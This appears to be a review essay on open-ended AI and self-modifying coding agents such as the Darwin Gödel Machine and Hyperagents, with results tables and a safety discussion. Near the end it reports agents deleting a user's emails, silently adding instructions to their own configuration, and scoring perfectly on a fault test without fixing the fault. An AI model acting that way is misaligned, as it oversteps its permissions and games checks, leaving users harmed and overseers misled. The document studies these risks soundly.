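Almost any progress would fit this argument, because developers of every technology look for weaknesses and try to fix them. The argument explains little unless it also predicts what happens when they stop. The ProRL model is useful evidence because it had nearly stopped improving on its old data and then improved again on new tasks. R-Zero tests the opposite case, in which people leave the model to choose its own problems, and the gains soon stopped.

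The division of work could change. Current models write much of the code that new environments need, as OMNI-EPIC's model did for its robot. A long run would count in favour of autonomous exploration if a model chose the new environments, nobody corrected its choices, and its scores kept rising on tests it had not chosen.

### Two predictions and the record since

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues predicted that a model trained on a fixed dataset would have gaps that only new data could fill. The experiments with ProRL's model and with teachers' solutions support a modest version of this prediction. But Absolute Zero's models improved at mathematics by practising on code, so the prediction is less reliable for skills a model can build from others it already has.

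Two years later, Hughes and colleagues predicted that improvement in models "trained on passive data by scaling alone will soon plateau". Models have improved greatly since then, but developers combined scaling with reinforcement learning, tools, synthetic data and many attempts per problem, so the improvement does not refute the prediction. The change of method does not confirm it either, since a company may switch to a cheaper source of progress before the old one runs out. Testing the prediction would require continuing to enlarge models trained only on existing text and measuring them without these additions.

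Hughes and colleagues also noted that developers regularly retrain their models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions with people. The data stays fixed while each model trains but changes from one model to the next, so even pretraining is less static than the prediction assumes.

In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. If the proof is correct, it is the most striking evidence that models can now go beyond their data, since no dataset contained it. It would show that systems that began by imitating human text are not confined to known results. Whether continual exploration during training was necessary would remain unclear, because a system can also explore while people are using it.

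### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and search during use

Researchers can use open models to roughly separate the contributions of pretraining, reinforcement learning and search during use. After pretraining alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2 per cent of new competition problems with one attempt at each. Reinforcement learning raised this to 28.3 per cent. The base model would have reached 69.1 per cent if given 256 attempts and a perfect way to recognise a correct answer. Search during use can therefore contribute more than reinforcement learning, provided that the results can be checked.

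Mathematics often meets that condition, because a program can verify a formal proof. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a certain proof, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of finding it at least once. If reinforcement learning raised the model's chance to one in 100, 100 attempts would have about the same chance of success. Someone who sees only the finished proof can't tell whether it came from the extra training or the extra attempts.

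The three also depend on one another. Without pretraining, almost no attempt would earn a reward, so reinforcement learning could hardly begin. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use a long search well. The software around the model matters too. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 with and without a provider adapter.

For the strongest commercial models, there is not enough public information to tell how much each part contributed. Outsiders can test the finished models but generally not the base models behind them, so they cannot measure pass@256 before and after reinforcement learning. They would also need to know which environments a model trained in, how many attempts preceded a successful proof and how much guidance people gave. The controlled experiments used much smaller models, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Absolute Zero's results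 suggest that larger models may combine skills more readily, while R-Zero's suggest that they may reach the same limits later.

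## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent consists of a language model's weights and ordinary software, including the harness that made such a difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. An agent that can program could edit its own software, then use the improved version to make the next edit. Several research groups have built such agents, using archives and stepping stones from evolutionary search.

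### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes usually break a program, the problem Ray faced with Tierra, but a language model trained on code can propose changes that make sense. If a program crashes on empty files, for example, a random mutation might delete a bracket, while a language model can add a check for empty files. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) gives Evolution through Large Models as an example of using a language model to mutate programs. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, add that older self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, and that language models make this search much smaller.

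FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2024, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) use language models to write and revise programs, then keep the programs that score well. FunSearch looks for mathematical discoveries, while AlphaEvolve covers a broader range of scientific and algorithmic problems. In both, people choose the problem and decide how to score the answers, so the systems search only for solutions.

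Earlier systems depended on people even more. EURISKO, from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own rules for solving problems. But according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of the results. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will increase its expected reward. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, since a new testing tool, for instance, might help one agent and confuse another. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore tries each change and measures what happens.

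It starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. A language model reads the logs from the parent's test tasks and proposes one general improvement, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
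4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks and gives promising children more.
5. It stores the child if the code runs and the child can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The last step is a minimal criterion, which excludes agents that can no longer modify anything without ranking the others.

The team used two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains problems from real Python projects, which often require changes to several files. Polyglot covers several programming languages and mostly involves a single file. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another that could only show or overwrite whole files. After 80 rounds on each benchmark, these were the best scores:

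| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The search selected its best agents partly by their scores on these same tasks, which favours lucky agents as well as good ones. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

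Self-modification accounts for only part of the gain. The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points in the full system and by 19 points when the first agent made every change. The full system also produced a larger share of child agents that could still edit code, 51.3 per cent compared with 32.5 per cent. Both differences are consistent with agents becoming better at modifying code as they evolved.

The version without an archive is a weak comparison, because it had to build on its latest agent even after a harmful change. A version that always built on the best agent is a fairer comparison, and it still scored about 10 points below the full system on SWE-bench. In the full system's run, two of the final agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, as one would expect if weak agents can be stepping stones. However, Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot,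 where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

The agents mostly improved their tools and working methods. They learned to view selected lines, replace short passages of text, make several attempts at a task, and have a language model choose the best attempt. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, whereas training a language model with reinforcement learning changes its weights.

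Some of these changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent's software scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved version scored 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, the evolved software raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one point each. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need less elaborate software on current coding benchmarks, so later models may make some of these changes unnecessary.

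### Sharing discoveries between branches

An archive preserves useful inventions but does not combine them. If one branch of the DGM's family tree produces a better search tool and another produces a better editor, neither branch automatically gets both. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by choosing two parents at a time and giving each the records of both parents' experience. Each parent then produces a child.

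They choose the parents with a version of the novelty measure from novelty search. An agent's behaviour description is the list of test tasks it solves, and its novelty is its average distance from the four most similar agents. The selection score is

score = success rate × √novelty

An agent with a success rate of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while one with a success rate of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20. The second agent would be the preferred parent because it solves a more unusual set of tasks.

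Weng and colleagues compared their method with their own version of the DGM, which they ran until it had produced the same number of agents. Their method reached 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 88.3 per cent on Polyglot, while the DGM reached 56.7 and 68.3 per cent. Both methods switched to a stronger language model partway through, so the comparison is fair, but part of each method's improvement came from the new model.

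The family trees suggest that sharing helped by combining improvements from different branches. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool improvements that drove the gains on SWE-bench. Their best agent had eight of them, while the best DGM agent had five. The DGM had also discovered the other four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

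The DGM's agents can rewrite their tools, but not the procedure that analyses their failures and proposes changes. People wrote that procedure specifically for coding. The DGM also relies on self-modification being a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at modifying itself. Practising an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would not bring this benefit.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies the whole program, including itself. The meta agent's first instruction is simply to modify any part of the code. The system otherwise keeps the DGM's archive and its cycle of choosing, changing and testing agents.

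On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved by about as much as the original DGM. Two other tasks tested whether the method extends beyond coding. In paper review, an agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forwards and then had to write one for a new goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible.

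The team ran each version five times, with 100 rounds per run. These are the median scores on test tasks, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| First meta agent makes every change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
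| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The zeros for paper review are misleading. The first agent scored 0.0 because it did not answer in the required format, so the program counted every answer as wrong. Its underlying model may have been able to judge papers reasonably well from the start. One agent that accepted 99 per cent of papers was right 49 per cent of the time, so learning the format alone can raise the score from zero to about 0.5. The upper limit of 0.560 without an archive suggests that at least one of those runs reached that level.

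Robot reward design gives clearer evidence that the archive helps, since the first agent's score was not zero and the confidence intervals with and without an archive do not overlap. The full system's agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted DGM's agents often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. However, the test involved only one robot and two tasks, and the full system's advantage over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant in either area. An editable procedure therefore did about as well as one that people had designed for the job, which saves them that work.

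### Learning how to improve

An agent could score well on paper review without getting better at improving itself. To distinguish the two, Zhang and colleagues moved meta agents from the earlier runs to an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agents fixed and gave them 50 rounds to improve a task agent.

| What they transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy |
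|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The procedure for making improvements was evidently the useful part. The evolved meta agents recorded which changes had worked and stored plans for later versions. Some also checked whether a task agent was giving nearly the same answer every time.

These gains are real but easy to overestimate, because the first grading agent also scored zero due to the format of its answers. After 200 rounds in which the whole system could keep modifying itself, runs that started from transferred agents scored 0.640 and runs that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience helped the agents improve sooner but did not clearly raise their final scores.

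In these experiments, people still wrote the rule for choosing parents. It gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and n is the number of the agent's children whose code ran. An invented archive of four agents, for which m is 0.4, shows how it works:

| Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
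|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |

The best agent has only a 15 per cent chance because it already has four children.

In a separate experiment, agents started by selecting options at random and could rewrite the selection rule. They soon invented versions of a well-known method that gives a bonus to rarely chosen options, much like count-based exploration. The median score, averaged over paper review and robot reward design, was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-written rule. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that agents can change how they explore, but not that they do it better than people.

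### Search judged by a fixed benchmark

Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or accelerating improvement in hyperagents. They list several limits: the range of tasks was fixed, the underlying language models never changed, and the agents could not alter how the program evaluated them. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

Each of these systems searches for agents that do well on a static benchmark, so it may seem odd to use them as evidence against static benchmarks. The space of possible programs has no fixed limit, but the tasks stay the same throughout. In Jiang and colleagues' terms, the systems explore how to do given tasks rather than which tasks to learn.

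The experiments support a narrower claim from novelty search, that always following the highest score can be a poor way to raise it. In the DGM, choosing only the best agent as a parent worked less well than sometimes choosing a weaker one. But the score was still useful for choosing parents. The DGM favours high-scoring ones, and in *Hyperagents* purely random selection had the lowest median of the three selection methods.

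The plateau in *Hyperagents* is weaker evidence that fixed tasks limit growth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may have caused the plateau, but the frozen language model is another plausible cause, since better software can improve the same model's performance only so far. A direct test would run the same system once with fixed tasks and once with a growing set, then compare the best agents on tasks that neither run had used. RLVE's experiments made a similar comparison for training a model's weights, but none of these studies has made it for agents that rewrite their own code.

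Improving an agent on a fixed benchmark can still help it with other tasks. Practice on tasks involving papers and robots produced a procedure that also worked for grading mathematics, and the agent that the DGM evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, double the first agent's score. But a fixed benchmark cannot show whether an agent has lost skills that the benchmark does not test. If an agent became better at fixing Python code but worse at explaining it, its score would show only the improvement.

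Companies are now pursuing these ideas. Sakana AI, which helped develop the DGM, has set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo that aims to make self-improvement work with modest computing resources. Meta hosted much of the work on *Hyperagents*.

### Control and creativity

A search that only produced what its developers expected would be of little use, but surprising results are harder to supervise. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) illustrate this trade-off with two imaginary societies that want to develop a certain technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they can tell one another, which is safer but would probably slow progress a great deal. Ecoffet and colleagues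 do not know where the best balance lies and treat this as a research question.

They also distinguish three things that can come apart in an open-ended search:

- The ideal objective is what the developers really want, including that nobody gets hurt.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use birth control. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the objective, such as a classifier's accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is often only a guess about what will lead to good results, which leaves more room for the outcome to differ from what the developers wanted.

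Ecoffet and colleagues argue that such differences are not always bad, since people value justice, love and creativity partly because they do more than maximise their number of descendants. This is a fair point about human history, but it gives developers little reason to expect an artificial search to depart from its incentives in equally welcome ways.

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires that observers can learn from a system's output, and they also want developers to keep that output understandable to people. This aim is sensible but may be hard to achieve even for today's systems. The best SWE-bench agent in *Group-Evolving Agents* came from eight rounds of changes that added 9,663 lines of code. A programmer could read all of them but would struggle to work out how they interact, and the next agent might soon arrive with thousands more. Learnability, as Hughes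 and colleagues define it, also requires only that people's predictions improve on average, which could happen even if people missed a dangerous change.

### Whether safety must come first

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper that appeared at a leading machine learning conference in July 2026, use the same definition to argue for caution. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

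1. An open-ended system will always go on to produce something harder to predict than what it has produced so far.
2. A safety test of its present output may therefore not apply to its later output.
3. Developers need ways to reassess and control the system as it changes, and they need them before they deploy it.

The first step follows from the definition. The second is reasonable, but unpredictable output is not necessarily harmful. How much a system's novelty matters for safety depends on what its output can do. A program like Picbreeder could surprise people with new images forever without endangering anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their discussion of alignment with human values, saying that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure.

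Their examples also come from agents that are not fully open-ended. They cite a report of an agent that began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first, and another of an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the second agent's change in behaviour for two weeks. These cases are good evidence that agents with long-term memory and the power to edit themselves can drift from their instructions, but not that a search for novelty makes the problem worse.

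Sheth and colleagues call for safety before deployment in their title, but for safety before "further development" in their stated position. The first demand is easier to defend because developers can study these systems in isolation, and it would be difficult to learn how to control them without building any. The second could rule out some of the research that Sheth and colleagues want.

### Precautions and their limits

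Developers can restrict what a program can do even if they cannot predict how it will change. In the DGM experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its effect on other systems. They also set strict time limits, monitored code changes and recorded each agent's ancestry so that people could trace the source of a change. Weng and colleagues used sandboxes too. In *Hyperagents*, the agents ran in containers with no general access to outside networks, and the team hid the final test tasks from the agents and published logs of the runs.

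A higher score does not guarantee a better agent. In one DGM experiment, an agent got a perfect score on a measure of a particular fault without fixing the fault. Hiding the scoring code from the agents made such cases less common but did not eliminate them. Sakana AI reports similar failures in its own work, including changes that passed benchmarks but did not work in practice, and treats them as the central engineering problem of self-improvement.

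Zhang and colleagues warn in *Hyperagents* that today's safeguards may become inadequate as systems grow more capable and change faster than people can check them. They kept the evaluation outside the agents' control partly for safety, but they suspect the fixed evaluation limited progress. Letting agents rewrite their own tests might remove that limit, but developers would then need an independent way to tell whether the agents had improved.
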